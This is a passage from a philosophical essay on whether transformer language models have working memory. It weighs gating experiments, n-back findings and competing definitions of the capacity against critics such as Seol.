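Some critics accept that a machine could have working memory but think that a transformer lacks the necessary parts. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that working memory needs a gate to control what enters it, and a way to actively maintain the contents and protect them from distraction. Seol's evidence includes recordings from monkeys' prefrontal neurons, which kept firing during a delay after the location the monkeys had to remember was no longer visible. A transformer's context accumulates, and in Seol's view, making it longer makes more information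 available to the model but doesn't add working memory. Seol also says that standard attention has no separate gate, because a single operation both ranks the items and retrieves them.

An earlier experiment counts against part of this argument. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) adapted a task designed to study gating. The model keeps track of two slots, each containing a symbol. For example, slot A might start with 4 and slot B with 3. At every step, the model judges whether a new symbol matches the one in a given slot, then either stores the new symbol there or ignores it.

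| Instruction | Slot | New symbol | Correct answer | Contents afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store | A | 5 | different | A: 5, B: 3 |
| Store | B | 3 | same | A: 5, B: 3 |
| Ignore | B | 4 | different | A: 5, B: 3 |
| Ignore | A | 5 | same | A: 5, B: 3 |

A transformer with only two layers, each with two attention heads, learned to do this perfectly. In its second layer, entries marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and entries marked "ignore" received 0.4%. When Traylor and colleagues altered the model's internal activity so that a stored entry looked like an ignored one, attention moved away from that entry every time.

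They trained 20 more models from different random starting values. Five scored 100% on the task and the rest scored at least 94%, but many of those below 100% failed similar interventions, with scores as low as 49%. Those models had probably found some other way to do the task, so a high task score alone was not enough to tell whether a model had learned to gate.

A transformer can therefore learn a gate that nobody built into it. Seol could reply that this gate is still part of retrieval, and that the symbols stay in the text without anything maintaining them. Both points are correct, but they rule out working memory only if it requires separate parts for control and storage, rather than just a way to keep irrelevant items out of the decision. Traylor and colleagues trained small models on this one task and did not test them with new symbols or more than two slots, so large pretrained models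 may not gate in this way.

Seol's comparison also leaves out the model's running vectors. In the "Imagine" example, they have to carry John Lennon's name from one layer to the next until the model uses it. This is closer to active maintenance than anything in the context window, though it lasts for only one pass through the network.

### What counts as "lower" in a transformer

Morgan's canon favours explanations that use lower capacities, but it is unclear which capacities count as lower in a transformer. Token prediction can't count as lower, because it describes everything a language model does, including whatever we would rank highest. The ranking of other processes depends on which kind of simplicity we choose, just as it does for animals. For example, copying the target letter and comparing it is more straightforward than the indirect method that Gong's one-layer networks used to detect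 matches, but it takes two layers, so it would rank higher if we counted layers.

Halina draws a narrower rule from Heyes's work, which is to rule out known simple processes first. This rule doesn't need a ranking. In transformers, copying and retrieval by matching count as known simple processes, because researchers have found attention heads that do both and have evidence for them from outside memory tests.

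Copying is enough to explain how models repeat fifty digits, so that result is not evidence of a richer process. Retrieval by matching explains many of the errors in n-back. A model that only searched for an earlier copy of the current letter would answer "match" to a lure as readily as to a true match, and the median model in Gong's study came close to this. But in 81% of comparisons between a true match and a lure at 2-back, Qwen2.5 14B favored "match" more strongly for the true match, so its answers must also have depended on the letter's position.

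The rule works better here than the canon because it leads to a definite prediction, which fits some models more closely than others. But it doesn't determine whether a simple process replaces the capacity or is part of it. Familiarity was a true alternative to working memory in the monkeys' picture test, but retrieval by matching may not be one in a model. People may also retrieve words from memory by matching cues, so this process could be part of working memory.

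### How finely to describe the capacity

Whether a mechanism can realise a capacity depends on how detailed the description of the capacity is. Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with belief. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system that never feels it has no beliefs. But if having beliefs only means choosing between actions based on the circumstances, a chess computer has them.

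"Working memory" can loosely mean temporary access to items under interference or, more strictly, a limited store with active maintenance. How well the same findings fit the term depends on the definition.

| Finding | Temporary access under interference | Limited store with active maintenance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakening other letters improves n-back | Supports it | Doesn't show that a store was full |
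| Earlier letters stay in the input | Compatible, since access can still fail | Counts against it, since nothing has to maintain them |
| Models repeat fifty digits | Compatible, since the digits hardly compete | Counts against a small store |
| A small transformer learns to ignore entries | Supports it | Shows control, but not maintenance |

Someone who uses the loose description can accept interference as the mechanism of a working memory limit, while someone who uses the strict one can accept every finding in the table and conclude that interference has replaced working memory as the explanation.

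The loose description is too broad. A web browser's find command gives temporary access to the words on a page, and it stops at every "Maria" when we want only one of them, but nobody would say it has working memory. We could exclude it by requiring the system to use the items in several kinds of task and update them as the task changes. Researchers would then have to show that a model does both with the same mechanism, which Gong's experiments on a single task can't establish.

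The strict description of working memory as a special, limited short-term store may not fit people. Some psychologists reject such a store, and if they are right, we will still say that people have working memory, but we will have learned that it isn't a limited store. The strict description is therefore a poor test of whether machines have working memory.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend the use of minimal descriptions if they come from a plausible theory and researchers make clear which sense they intend. One worry is that this makes the claim true by definition. They reply that a good minimal description picks out a real kind of mental state, even if it omits much of what the human version involves. To count as such a description, "temporary access under interference" would have to predict how the same models behave on tasks other than n-back.

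Millière and Rathkopf expect researchers to revise their descriptions of capacities as they learn more about the mechanisms. This is reasonable, but a researcher could keep revising the definition of working memory until it included or excluded models, as they preferred. Testing each revised definition on new results would guard against this.

The choice of description also affects which systems seem most like us. Gong's smallest LSTM got worse at n-back as n rose, and so did a state-space model, which also carries a summary forward instead of looking back at the text. Their scores show a pattern similar to a pretrained transformer's. The small LSTM is the better candidate for a human-like limit under the strict description, because it seems to run out of storage capacity, while the loose description favors the transformer, whose letters all remain available and interfere with one another.
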